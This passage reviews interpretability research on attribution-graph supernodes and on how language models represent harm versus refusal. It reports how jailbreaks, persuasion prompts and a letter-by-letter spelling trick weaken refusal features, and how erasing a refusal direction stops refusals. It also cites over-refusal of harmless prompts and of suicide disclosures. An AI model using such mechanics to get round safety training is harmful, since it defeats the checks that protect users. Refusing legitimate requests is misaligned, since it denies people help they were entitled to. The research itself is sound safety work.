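Three recent methods automate the grouping. Their developers tested all three on prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". To answer "Austin", a model would normally have to work out that the state is Texas, which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. A good method should therefore find a supernode for Texas.

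### Grouping by activity on related prompts

A feature that is active on "is" in the Dallas prompt might respond to the verb, or it might help to produce the next word. Birardi and Paulo tell these apart with probe prompts. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five similar prompts about them, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". Birardi and Paulo record where each feature's activation peaks in every probe, and fixed rules assign the feature one of four roles:

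- A dictionary feature peaks on one particular content word, such as "Texas", in at least 80 per cent of the probes.
- A "say X" feature peaks on function words such as "is" or "the" near the word X, and lies at layer 7 or later.
- A relationship feature is active across much of the prompt.
- A concept feature peaks on several related content words.

Features with the same role and name form a supernode. For example, one layer 20 feature peaks on "is" in the Dallas prompt but on "is", "the" and "as" in the probes, mostly just before "capital", so its name under the rules is "say capital".

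The Dallas graph has 1,182 features, and the method groups 458 of them into eight supernodes. A human-annotated graph for the same prompt has 21 features in five supernodes. The method's supernodes carry 53 per cent of the influence from the prompt to the output, compared with 30 per cent for the human-annotated ones.

Birardi and Paulo tested the supernodes by suppressing those for one state, amplifying those for another, and checking whether the model named the second state's capital. They repeated the test with book authors, company founders and painters' first names. As a control, they used random features with the same number in each layer.

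| Subject | Pairs | Success with supernodes (%) | Success with random features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8 | 0.7 |
| Books | 90 | 77.8 | 0.0 |
| Products | 132 | 41.7 | 7.6 |
| Paintings | 90 | 18.9 | 1.1 |

A swap counts as a success if any of seven combinations of supernodes works at a suitable strength. The random features had only three attempts per pair, but that can hardly explain the 72-point gap. The most influential features in the graph, chosen regardless of their labels, succeeded on only 4.2 per cent of the state capitals. With Dallas as the target, the automatic supernodes worked for 40 of the 49 other states and the human-made ones for 38.

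In three of the four subjects, the random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled ones did. So if removing a "refusal" supernode from a harm map stops the refusals, that isn't enough to conclude that the label is right. A more convincing test would also amplify the supernode on a harmless request and check that the model refuses.

The method has so far worked only on factual recall. Birardi and Paulo did not measure how much the groups depend on the thresholds, which they had adjusted on pilot examples. Naming features after words in the probes could also produce misleading labels for harmful requests. For example, a feature for access without consent might end up in a supernode called "password".

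### Grouping by causes and effects

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, compare units by what activates them and what they promote. They use the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, although the method would also work with features. For a neuron with activation $m$, they compute two lists of numbers:

$$\text{in}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \text{out}_j = m\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial m}.$$

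Here $x_i$ is the vector for token $i$ of the prompt, and $y_j$ is the score of a possible next token $j$. The first list estimates how much each prompt token contributed to the neuron's activation. The second estimates how much the neuron contributed to each possible next token. Together, the two lists form the neuron's attribution profile.

Let $a$ be the cosine similarity between two neurons' first lists and $b$ the similarity between their second lists. ADAG replaces negative values with zero and takes the harmonic mean,

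$$s = \frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

If two neurons both respond to "password" ($a = 0.9$) but promote mostly different words ($b = 0.1$), $s$ is only 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. If one promotes a refusal and the other opposes it, $b$ is negative and $s$ is zero. ADAG averages $s$ over all prompts in which both neurons appear. It then applies spectral clustering, which tends to group similar neurons together. The researcher chooses the number of clusters.

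Arora and colleagues divided the neurons for the capitals prompts into 64 clusters. Almost no pairs of neurons in the same cluster had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10.3 per cent of pairs under ordinary k-means clustering of the same profiles. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when clusters are well separated, was only 0.19, so many neurons could plausibly belong to more than one cluster.

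Language models then describe each cluster. One model proposes a description, and another uses it to predict the cluster's profile. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real profiles. On eight supernodes that researchers had picked by hand for the Dallas prompt, the automatic descriptions scored 0.774 for what activates a group and 0.812 for what it promotes, while a human expert's descriptions scored 0.779 and 0.648. The automatic scores are for the best of 20 attempts, which gives them some advantage.

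The method also found useful clusters in a case of harmful advice. An impatient user writes that five pills are left over from breakfast and there is no time to check which one comes next. The model sometimes recommends taking all five. Arora and colleagues traced about 150 variants of this prompt, formed 20 clusters, and set each cluster to zero or doubled it, generating 50 replies each time. When they left the clusters unchanged, 28 per cent of the replies gave harmful advice.

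| Label of the cluster | Harmful replies, set to zero (%) | Harmful replies, doubled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88 | 20 |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12 | 90 |
| Medication safety deflection | 0 | 38 |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0 | 52 |

The first label fits the results, since removing a cluster that steers the model towards safety should make harmful advice more common. Removing it also raised the share of incoherent replies from 5 to 21 per cent. The third label does not fit, because removing a cluster that deflects unsafe requests should have increased harmful advice, but there was none. Arora and colleagues point out that the fourth cluster seems to support following instructions in general, which its label doesn't suggest. A plausible label in a harm map is therefore weak evidence of what a supernode does.

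### Grouping by description

The simplest of the three methods is to have a language model sort the descriptions. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) starts from a pruned graph of transcoder features in Gemma 2 2B. GPT-5 mini describes each feature using five texts that activate it and the tokens it most promotes or suppresses.

The same model then forms supernodes from the 50 most influential features. It goes through the rest in batches of 50, adding each feature to an existing supernode, leaving it out or, rarely, starting a new supernode. In a final pass, it merges equivalent supernodes and drops irrelevant ones. The instructions require it to keep "Texas", "say Texas" and "suppress Texas" separate. Annotation costs 3 to 6 cents for a graph of about 80 features and 61 cents for one of about 585.

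Patel and colleagues compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model reads a description of a supernode and has to pick which one of ten features belongs to it. In the other, it has to pick which five of ten texts activate the supernode's members.

| Supernodes | Correct features (%) | Correct texts (%) | Features grouped per graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6 | 81.8 | 33.7 |
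| Automatic, 50 most influential features | 80.8 | 81.7 | 26.9 |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4 | 83.2 | 207.5 |
| Random | 22.1 | 54.7 | – |

The pipeline's score of 93.4 per cent probably overstates its advantage over people. The nine wrong options come from ungrouped features. Once the pipeline has sorted the whole graph, most of these are features it classed as irrelevant, so they are easy to rule out. In the human graphs, many relevant features remain ungrouped, which makes the wrong options harder to rule out. The version limited to 50 features is a fairer comparison, but the test still favours a method that groups features by their descriptions, because the judge sees those descriptions too. On the texts, people and the pipeline did about equally well.

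A more direct test used 100 questions about capitals. The pipeline found a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. In two others, Patel and colleagues found relevant features that the pipeline had missed, and in the last, the pruned graph contained no relevant features. Suppressing the supernodes made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

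Automation also lets researchers search many graphs for unusual ones. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia and had another model select the ten most interesting, two of which they thought worth presenting. In one, the prompt described a highway that begins to follow "the North", and the model continued with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the prompt didn't mention water. Researchers could search the graphs of thousands of harmless requests in the same way to find any that contain a harm supernode.

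The pipeline ignores each feature's layer and position, as well as the edges between features. Its labels for arithmetic prompts were too coarse to show the known structure. In a harm map, it might combine an early feature that responds to the word "bomb" with a late one that represents a dangerous request because their descriptions are similar, which would hide the difference the map is meant to show.

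The three methods use different evidence, and their scores measure different things:

| Method | Compares units by | Number of groups depends on | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birardi and Paulo | Where they are active in similar prompts | Words in the probes | Swapping one answer for another |
| Arora and colleagues | What activates them and what they promote | The researcher | Predicting profiles, steering |
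| Patel and colleagues | Written descriptions | The language model | Picking out members, steering |

ADAG's grouping is useful for a harm map because it keeps opposing effects apart. None of the tests shows whether a supernode labelled "harmful request" would represent harm or merely a dangerous topic. Finding out would require matched prompts, as it does for a single harm direction.

### Are neurons already readable?

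ADAG groups neurons, while the other two methods group features from transcoders. Neurons have the practical advantage of being part of the model, so using them adds no reconstruction error. Many researchers have avoided them because a single neuron often seems to respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so would have to use the same neurons for different concepts.

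In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers had misread the evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi reports Cammarata's estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which treat the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation as separate "poles". He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained.

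Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures come from a neuron generalising step by step. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". Another responded to "pr", to some Bengali text and to encoded web addresses, which turned out to contain "pr" words when he decoded them. In an image model, a well-known neuron for cats and cars turned out to detect a V shape.

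Some researchers at OpenAI called the result a historic breakthrough, but interpretability specialists reacted more coolly. Mowshowitz considers it an important contribution that is overstated in places. He objects in particular that the apparent jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent interpretable neurons is based on figures that are not comparable. He also doubts that the result means interpretability will soon be solved.

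The result also depends on the standard for "one main job", which allows for smaller related jobs. Someone who looks long enough may find a theme in almost any set of examples. A stricter test would be to write down the proposed job and use it to predict the neuron's activity on new texts, much as ADAG scores its descriptions.

Even if Cammarata is right, a harm map would still need supernodes. One neuron he describes tracks a sense of righteousness when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. If neurons are this specific, a model may represent harm with many of them. Cammarata similarly considers deception a useful starting point but expects it to consist of finer parts. To compare neurons with transcoder features, Patel and colleagues also ran their pipeline on neurons, using the same 100 questions about capitals.

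### Restricting the map to one subject

A researcher who wants a map of one subject can filter the features before drawing edges. In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) did this for biology. They ran Gemma on a biology textbook and, for contrast, on world history and geology textbooks.

The researchers first shortlisted SAE features that were active often enough in the biology text, more typical of it than of the other books, or concentrated in particular chapters. An automated review then checked whether each feature's proposed concept was visible in the examples, belonged to biology, and was distinctive compared with the other books. Only features that passed became nodes.

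Winnicki and colleagues build two graphs from these nodes. The first links features that are active in the same sentences, paragraphs or chapters. If features $a$ and $b$ occur in $n_a$ and $n_b$ sentences and together in $n_{ab}$, the weight of their edge is

$$J_{ab} = \frac{n_{ab}}{n_a + n_b - n_{ab}}.$$

If one feature occurs in 50 sentences, another occurs in 30, and 20 sentences contain both, their overlap is $20/60 = 0.33$, the number of shared sentences divided by the number containing either feature. The second graph uses a transcoder to link features at layer 20 with features at layer 21 for a chosen passage. Where this graph is too dense, related features are merged into supernodes. The edges are then labeled with short phrases based on example sentences.

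In the first graph, different chapters activated different regions, and four sections on the respiratory system had distinct centres within a shared region. This is less surprising because the filter took into account whether features were concentrated in particular chapters, but the graph's layout did not use the chapter labels.

A map of harm would depend heavily on the contrast texts, just as a harm direction depends on the harmless prompts. Chemistry lessons and news reports about bombings would be better contrasts to requests about explosives than recipes would. The filter could also remove features for apology, negation or refusal, because they occur with many subjects. A map of explosives might then lose the nodes that link a harmful request to the reply. The existing graph covers only two adjacent layers, which is too few to show where such a link forms.

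### A concept graph for a whole model

The methods so far mostly explain single prompts, and their supernode names change from prompt to prompt. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) combines several responses into one graph per model. The paper studies how models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, including why some refuse to engage. The concept graphs are an exploratory addition.

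They collected responses from each of three small models (Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B) to 20 such disclosures. They then selected 20 responses that scored high on inattention, meaning the response overlooked signs of distress or danger.

For each response, they choose up to ten content words that distinguish it from the other responses, then build an attribution graph for the first token of each word. Each graph explains the token that appears in the response, even if the model used for attribution gives another token a higher probability. Some responses have fewer than ten suitable words, so there are 165 graphs in all.

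Next, they merge the token graphs of each response, treating a feature at a given layer and position as the same node in every graph. The feature has a rank between 0 and 1 in each graph, with lower ranks for more influential features and a rank of 1 if it is absent. Its importance is 1 minus its average rank. In a ten-word response, a feature that has a rank of 0.1 for two words and is absent for the other eight has an average rank of 0.82 and an importance of 0.18. A feature with a rank of 0.5 for all ten words has an importance of 0.5. The method therefore favours features that matter moderately throughout the response over those that matter greatly for one word, even a word that signals refusal, such as "sorry".

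Goel and colleagues keep the 100 most important features of each response and pool them by model. GPT-5 mini reads the features' descriptions, proposes 12 to 30 named concepts, and assigns each feature to a concept or to "other". In Llama's graph, 240 of the 640 pooled features are in "other".

To link two concepts $C$ and $D$, they add up all edges from features in $C$ to features in $D$ over all responses $j$:

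$$W_{C \to D} = \sum_j \sum_{u \in C,\; v \in D} \bar{A}^{(j)}_{u \to v}.$$

Here $\bar{A}^{(j)}_{u \to v}$ is the edge weight averaged over the token graphs of response $j$, with missing edges counted as zero.

The weights have signs, so they can cancel. Suppose "suicide risk" promotes "offer of support" with a weight of +0.6 in one response and suppresses it with −0.5 in another. The sum is

$$0.6 + (-0.5) = 0.1.$$

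Two responses with +0.05 each would give the same result, even though the concept has almost no effect in that case and strong effects that depend on the response in the first. Reporting the positive and negative totals separately would distinguish the two cases.

In the published graph for Qwen, the edge from the concepts for suicide risk to the one for support has a weight of −0.24. Goel and colleagues call this link weak and suggest that the model may represent the risk separately from writing the response. A small sum could also come from strong links of opposite sign that cancel out. The researchers record which responses contain each edge, but a count of those responses does not show whether the edge has the same sign in all of them.

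The other two graphs look different. In Gemma's graph, a concept for hedging and disclaimers appears in five of six responses. Llama's graph contains features for forum-style formatting and apology, while the concepts for depression and safety are only weakly or indirectly connected to the output. Many edges are not typical of the model, though. Only 136 of the 1,008 edges in Gemma's graph appear in more than one response.

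The graphs are also a poor guide to which layers represent a concept. Goel and colleagues place each concept at the average layer of its features, weighted by importance. A concept with two equally important features at layers 3 and 23 would appear at layer 13, where it has no features. To study where a model recognises harm, one would need to keep the early and late features as separate nodes.

Six or seven responses per model are too few to establish what is typical of that model. Qwen's graph is also only indirect evidence about Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model that wrote the responses. No transcoders were available for it, so Goel and colleagues traced its responses through a different model, Qwen3-1.7B.

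Even for the other two models, the conditions differed slightly. The models wrote their responses with weights compressed to 4 bits, while the attribution used a more precise format. The explained token was the attribution model's top prediction in 80 of the 95 token graphs for Gemma and Llama together but only 38 of the 70 for Qwen, or 118 of 165 overall. The other 47 graphs explain support for a token that the attribution model did not rank first.

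Goel and colleagues state that the graphs are descriptive and do not establish causes. All 20 responses were chosen because they were inattentive, so there are no attentive ones for comparison. The three models are also not the ones used in the paper's refusal experiments. Goel and colleagues suggest a direct test that would compare the graphs of matched responses in which a model refused or engaged, then change the candidate concepts and measure both refusal and the risk in the response.

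## Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A map of a refusal needs separate nodes for at least the subject of the request, its harmfulness, and the decision to refuse. The earlier questions about getting onto the neighbour's Wi-Fi and getting onto one's own have the same subject, but only the first is harmful. A model may still refuse both or answer both. If the map merges harmfulness with refusal, we can't tell whether a model that answers the first question failed to represent the harm or represented it and answered anyway.

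### How ordinary datasets merge harm and refusal

Many studies compare harmful requests that the model refuses with harmless requests that it answers. This leaves out two of the four possible combinations:

| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Usually included | Often left out |
| Harmless request | Often left out | Usually included |

To see why this matters, we can add a term for refusal to the earlier model of an activation:

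$$x_l = m_l + a\,t_l + b\,u_l + c\,r_l + \text{noise}.$$

As before, $a\,t_l$ is the part that depends on the subject and $b\,u_l$ is the part that depends on harm. The new factor $c$ is 1 if the model is going to refuse and 0 otherwise, and $r_l$ is the vector that represents refusal in layer $l$. If the two sets of requests cover the same subjects and differ by 1 in $b$, the difference of means is $u_l + r_l$. More examples of the same two kinds only make the estimate of this sum more precise.

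The missing combinations can separate the two vectors. Subtracting the average for answered harmful requests from the average for refused harmful requests leaves $r_l$. Subtracting the average for refused harmless requests instead leaves $u_l$. *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell*, a forum post whose experiments do not yet separate the two concepts, proposes comparing refusals of harmful and harmless requests to do so. Harmful requests that the model answers may be milder or less explicit than those it refuses, in which case the difference between these two groups would contain some harm as well as refusal.

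The confound affects the best-known result on refusal. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction mediates refusal in a wide range of open chat models. Adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests, and erasing it largely stops the model from refusing harmful ones. They computed the direction from harmful and harmless instructions. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, point out that later researchers often assumed that this direction represents harmfulness. But the direction could cause refusals either by making the model treat the request as harmful or by producing a refusal without changing how the model represents the request.

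### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Zhao and colleagues studied Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. Chat models receive each request inside a template, which adds a few tokens after the user's last word. The researchers had noticed that the models' refusals depend partly on these tokens, which suggested that the tokens help form the decision. They compared the activations at the last token of the request and the last token of the template, both of which can attend to the whole request.

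At each layer and position, they averaged the activations of refused harmful requests and of answered harmless requests. They then scored a new activation $h$ by

$$s = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}}).$$

A positive score means that $h$ is closer to the refused harmful requests than to the answered harmless ones. The test cases were harmful requests that the model had answered and harmless requests that it had refused.

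At the end of the request, answered harmful requests had positive scores on average and refused harmless requests had negative ones, so the activations there grouped mainly by harmfulness. At the end of the template, the signs were reversed, so the activations grouped mainly by refusal. This second pattern began in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama 2.

The sign of the score shows which concept contributes more at a position, but the position may also represent the other concept. Suppose an activation has one coordinate for harm and one for refusal, and the two averages are $(3, 1)$ and $(-3, -1)$. An answered harmful request at $(3, -1)$ has a cosine of 0.8 with the first average and −0.8 with the second, so its score is 1.6, even though this position also represents refusal.

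The refused harmless requests came from XSTest, whose harmless prompts sound dangerous. On average, their activations at the end of the request were still closer to those of harmless requests than to those of harmful ones. This also suggests that the activations there reflect whether a request is harmful, and not only its subject or wording.

Many individual requests don't follow the averages. Zhao and colleagues also averaged $s$ over all layers at the end of each request and used the sign of that average to classify the request. The table gives the percentage of requests classified correctly.

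| Model | Refused harmless requests (%) | Answered harmful requests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0 | 93.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.5 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 91.6 | 54.6 |

In Llama 3 and Qwen2, more than 40 per cent of the harmful requests that the models answered fall on the harmless side of zero. Either the models did not represent the harm in these cases, or zero is the wrong threshold. The idea that a model recognises harm but answers anyway therefore fits Llama 2 much better than the other two.

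Jailbreaks also differ in which scores they lower. Some lowered the refusal score but left the harmfulness score high. Prompts that used persuasion sometimes lowered the harmfulness score as well, and the classifier detected only 42 to 75 per cent of the successful ones, depending on the model.

### A steering test that reverses the answer

The clustering is only correlational evidence, so Zhao and colleagues also steered the models. They computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the template. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions averaged about 0.1, which is low but above chance for vectors with this many dimensions.

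Both directions can make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals in up to 94 per cent of cases and the refusal direction in up to 100 per cent. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. Refusal rates alone can't show whether the directions work differently, because both directions raise them.

The researchers therefore designed a task in which harm and refusal call for opposite answers. After each request, they added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model that treats the request as harmful should now give the agreeable answer, while a general push towards refusal should favour "No". In Qwen2, steering had these effects:

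| Request | Answer without steering | Steering | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Towards harmfulness | Shifts to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | No | Towards refusal | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmless | No | Away from refusal | Tends towards "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Certainly | Away from harmfulness | Shifts to "No" |
| Harmful | Certainly | Away from refusal | Mostly stays "Certainly" |

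The rows where the answer stays the same are weak evidence by themselves, since a direction with no influence on this question would not change it either. Steering a harmless request away from refusal is more informative. If the refusal direction represented harmfulness, reducing it should leave the answer at "No". Instead, the answer changes to "Certainly", which suggests that the direction mostly controls whether the model says something negative. Zhao and colleagues found similar results with other wordings of the question and in the other models.

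The test distinguishes harmfulness from refusal better than from topic. The harmless requests used to find the directions came from Alpaca, so they also differ from the harmful ones in topic. Steering towards "harmfulness" might partly make a request look as if it were about weapons or drugs, in which case "Certainly" would be a reasonable answer. The XSTest results make this less likely to be the whole explanation, but harmful and harmless prompts matched by topic would test it more directly.

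### Several refusal directions

Refusal itself may need more than one vector. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for whole regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. They describe each region as a cone,

$$r = \sum_i \lambda_i b_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

where the vectors $b_i$ are perpendicular to one another. In all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones with up to five dimensions. Two directions can therefore both increase refusal even though their cosine is zero. A map that groups nodes by cosine similarity would treat them as unrelated.

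Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 sets of prompts. Some asked for hate speech or help with crimes. Others lacked necessary information, asked for something the model can't do, or treated it as a person with a body. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were almost perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for incomplete or impossible requests.

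On 200 test prompts, steering along any of these directions nevertheless made the model refuse more harmful requests and also more harmless ones, with nearly the same trade-off between the two. The directions differed mainly in the form of refusal they produced. Some produced refusals that cited a policy, while others produced deflections or requests for missing information.

A single shared refusal vector could explain much of this. Suppose each measured direction is the sum of a common vector $r$ and a vector $t_k$ for the subject of set $k$. If these vectors are all perpendicular and the subject vectors have equal length $\|t\|$, the cosine between any two directions is

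$$\frac{\|r\|^2}{\|r\|^2 + \|t\|^2}.$$

It is 0.5 when $r$ and the subject vectors are equally long, which is in the middle of the typical range that Joad and colleagues report. All the directions would also contain $r$, so steering along any of them would cause refusals.

This can't be the full explanation, because some pairs of directions are nearly perpendicular, and many refusals of incomplete or impossible requests remained after the safety direction was weakened. Joad and colleagues also found a core of SAE features that many kinds of refusal share, along with features specific to certain subjects or styles. A map could represent the core as one supernode and keep separate nodes for the reasons behind a refusal.

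### Anthropic's map of a harmful request

The studies so far locate where models represent harm and refusal but show little about how one leads to the other. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used attribution graphs to trace this path in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Lindsey and colleagues' main example is a request for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Claude will advertise either product alone, but it refuses this request because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. The harm comes from the combination, so a node for either chemical alone can't represent it. Since Claude usually begins a refusal with "I apologize", they built the graph for the word "I". They then removed key groups of features from the model and recorded how the reply changed.

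The graph for "How do I make a bomb?" shows the stages more clearly:

1. The word "bomb" activates features for bombs and other weapons.
2. Together with "make", these activate features for making a bomb, which in turn activate features for requests about dangerous weapons.
3. Combined with features for a dialogue between a user and an assistant, they activate features for harmful requests and refusals.
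4. These promote "I" as the first word of the reply.

This fits the distinction between subject, harm and refusal, although the last two share a cluster in this graph. The graph is an estimate based on one prompt.

Lindsey and colleagues looked for the same structure more generally using the transcoder's global weights, which estimate how strongly features influence each other across many texts. They started from a general feature for harmful requests and traced back to the features that contribute most to it. Many of these represented specific dangers, such as backdoors in computer security, and were active in ordinary text as well as in chats. Tracing forwards from the general feature, they found refusal features in deeper layers.

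The researchers compared this structure with the graphs for 200 harmful prompts. Several dozen features were consistently influential when Claude refused, and these were strongly connected to each other in the global weights. The features also fell loosely into groups by meaning, which fits the evidence for several refusal directions. These results make the map more plausible, but they come from weights and attributions. The researchers did not test each general link by changing a specific danger and observing how the harmful-request features responded.

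One intervention tested part of the path, using a separate example in which a jailbreak hid the word "bomb" and Claude spelled it out letter by letter. According to the graph, Claude never combined the letters into a representation of the word before writing it. Even after the word was in the reply, the features for harmful requests were only weakly active. When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened a feature for making a bomb at that word, the harmful-request features became active and Claude could refuse immediately. When they instead strengthened features for bombs in general, the probability of a refusal rose to at most 6 per cent at any strength they used.

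This is good evidence that the subject and the harmful request are separate nodes, at least in this case. The effect is a less certain guide to how the model normally works, because the researchers set the feature to ten times the value it reached later in the reply. They also had to let attention change in response, so part of the path runs through attention, which the graph does not explain.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the map develops in two stages. The model may learn many specific categories of harm during pretraining, and later training may connect them to a general concept of a harmful request and then to refusal. Their evidence is that dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. But this may simply be because pretraining text contains few refusals. Comparing the model before and after safety training would be a stronger test.

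Lindsey and colleagues also suspect that the refusal direction from earlier studies may represent harm in general rather than refusal. This seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues, who found that the direction at the end of the template mainly represents refusal. The two groups studied different models with different methods, and Lindsey and colleagues note that Claude may have had stronger safety training. A direction computed by comparing harmful requests that a model refused with harmless ones it answered could also represent both harm and refusal, in proportions that depend on the model, layer and token.

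### Testing the link from harm to refusal

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the link from harm to refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took SAE features that point roughly along the refusal direction and selected those with the largest estimated effect on refusals in each of seven categories of harm. Features selected in all seven categories became the refusal set (7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama). The remaining selected features in each category became the harm set.

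Weakening the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48 per cent in Gemma and 51 per cent in Llama. Weakening much larger sets of random features reduced it by only 5 and 19 per cent. This supports an influence edge from specific harms to something all seven categories share.

It is less clear that this common element is refusal. A feature for harmful requests in general would also appear in every category, so it would count as a refusal feature under this definition. The edge could therefore correspond to the first half of Anthropic's map, which runs from specific dangers to a general concept of harm, or to the second half, or to both. Harmless requests that the model refuses could help distinguish the two kinds of feature. A refusal feature should be active on them, whereas a feature for harmful requests should stay inactive unless the model has mistaken the request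 for a harmful one.

Yeo and colleagues also compared successful jailbreaks with more explicit versions of the same requests. In Llama, the refusal features were 40 per cent less active in the jailbreaks, but the harm features were only 10 per cent less active. In Gemma, the figures were 73 and 49 per cent. The jailbreaks seem to have left most of the harm representation intact in Llama, but to have weakened both the harm and refusal features in Gemma.

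A link between harm and refusal can also depend on both being active at once. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary experiments on 129 two-option multiple-choice questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent when a statement of harmful intent preceded each question. Even then, a feature that marks correct answers was still more active on the right option in most cases.

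The researchers traced the errors to attention heads that normally look for the correct answer. We can write a head's attention score for an option as a sum over pairs of features,

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_i\, \beta_j\, M_{ij},$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ at the position that attends, $\beta_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ at the option, and $M_{ij}$ depends on the head's weights. For a feature that is active when the model refuses and offers an alternative, paired with a feature that detects harm, $M_{ij}$ is strongly negative. If $\alpha_i = 2$, $\beta_j = 3$ and $M_{ij} = -0.1$, the pair lowers the score by 0.6. If either feature is inactive, it has no effect.

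Weakening the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93 per cent, but weakening the harm feature on the correct option did not reliably help. Strengthening the harm feature on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81 per cent, which fits the proposed mechanism. The researchers suggest that the model may spread its detection of harm over more features and layers than it uses for this kind of refusal. An attribution graph that holds attention fixed would not show the interaction, even if it contained both nodes.

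### Features upstream of refusal in Gemma

In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) looked for concepts that could turn an answer into a refusal. They worked with Gemma-2-2b-it, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They started with three harmless prompts that they expected the model to come close to refusing, rather than with requests it refuses. Gemma answered all three prompts, which asked for a strategy for hugging a person, help with a laboratory experiment on a new bacterium, and advice on getting a client to pay for a service.

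They measured refusal as the projection of the final token's activation at layer 15 onto the refusal direction $\hat r$. They then computed how this projection changes with the activations at layer 5. The score of an SAE feature with direction $d_i$ is

$$g_i = \sum_p d_i \cdot \nabla_{x_{5,p}}\left(\hat r \cdot x_{15,\text{final}}\right),$$

where $p$ runs over the tokens of the prompt. This is an influence edge from a feature to the refusal direction, added up over all positions.

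The highest-scoring features usually related to a harmful interpretation of the prompt. For the hug prompt, they included sexual content and sexual violence, and for the payment prompt, scams and fakes. The features with the most negative scores for the hug prompt related to friendly situations, such as greetings and farewells. In a map, these negative edges show which interpretations make a refusal less likely.

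For the laboratory prompt, one of the top features represented infectious diseases. When the researchers added it to the activations at the prompt's tokens, Gemma refused and mentioned a potentially dangerous pathogen. Adding the refusal direction also caused a refusal, but with a more general warning about bacteria. Features for death and apocalyptic events also changed the reply, though those for apocalyptic events had to be added at greater strength. In the hugging example, randomly chosen features had a smaller effect on the refusal projection than the top features.

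The infectious-disease feature appears to represent a topic, yet it can cause a refusal even when the user's intent has not changed. It may do so by activating a concept of harm or by influencing refusal more directly. Lee and colleagues did not measure a separate harm direction, so the experiment can't distinguish these paths. A reader of the post also cautioned that a model may decide to refuse first and produce a reason afterwards, so the mention of a pathogen is weaker evidence about the path than the change in the refusal projection.

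The score $g_i$ also doesn't include how active the feature is, so it can pick out a feature that is inactive on the actual prompt but would cause a refusal if it were strong. The method is therefore better at finding possible causes of refusal than actual ones. Lee and colleagues expect it to work less well on requests that the model already refuses, because the refusal projection may have levelled off.

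Three prompts chosen by hand are too few to show how often these paths occur. The choice of layer 5 was also arbitrary. Adding the derivatives over all tokens can hide effects at individual tokens, and at least one top feature had no clear interpretation. The results are useful for generating hypotheses, but a general map would need many randomly selected prompts and several layers.

### Refusing people who disclose suicidal thoughts

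The difference between subject, harm and refusal matters in practice when someone tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts. The person is usually expressing distress or looking for support, not asking for instructions. In the behavioural part of *Risk and Refusal*, Goel and colleagues gave eight models such disclosures from three datasets. Most of the models rarely refused, but Phi-4-mini declined or failed to engage in 20.9 to 28.4 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 9.5 to 18.9 per cent.

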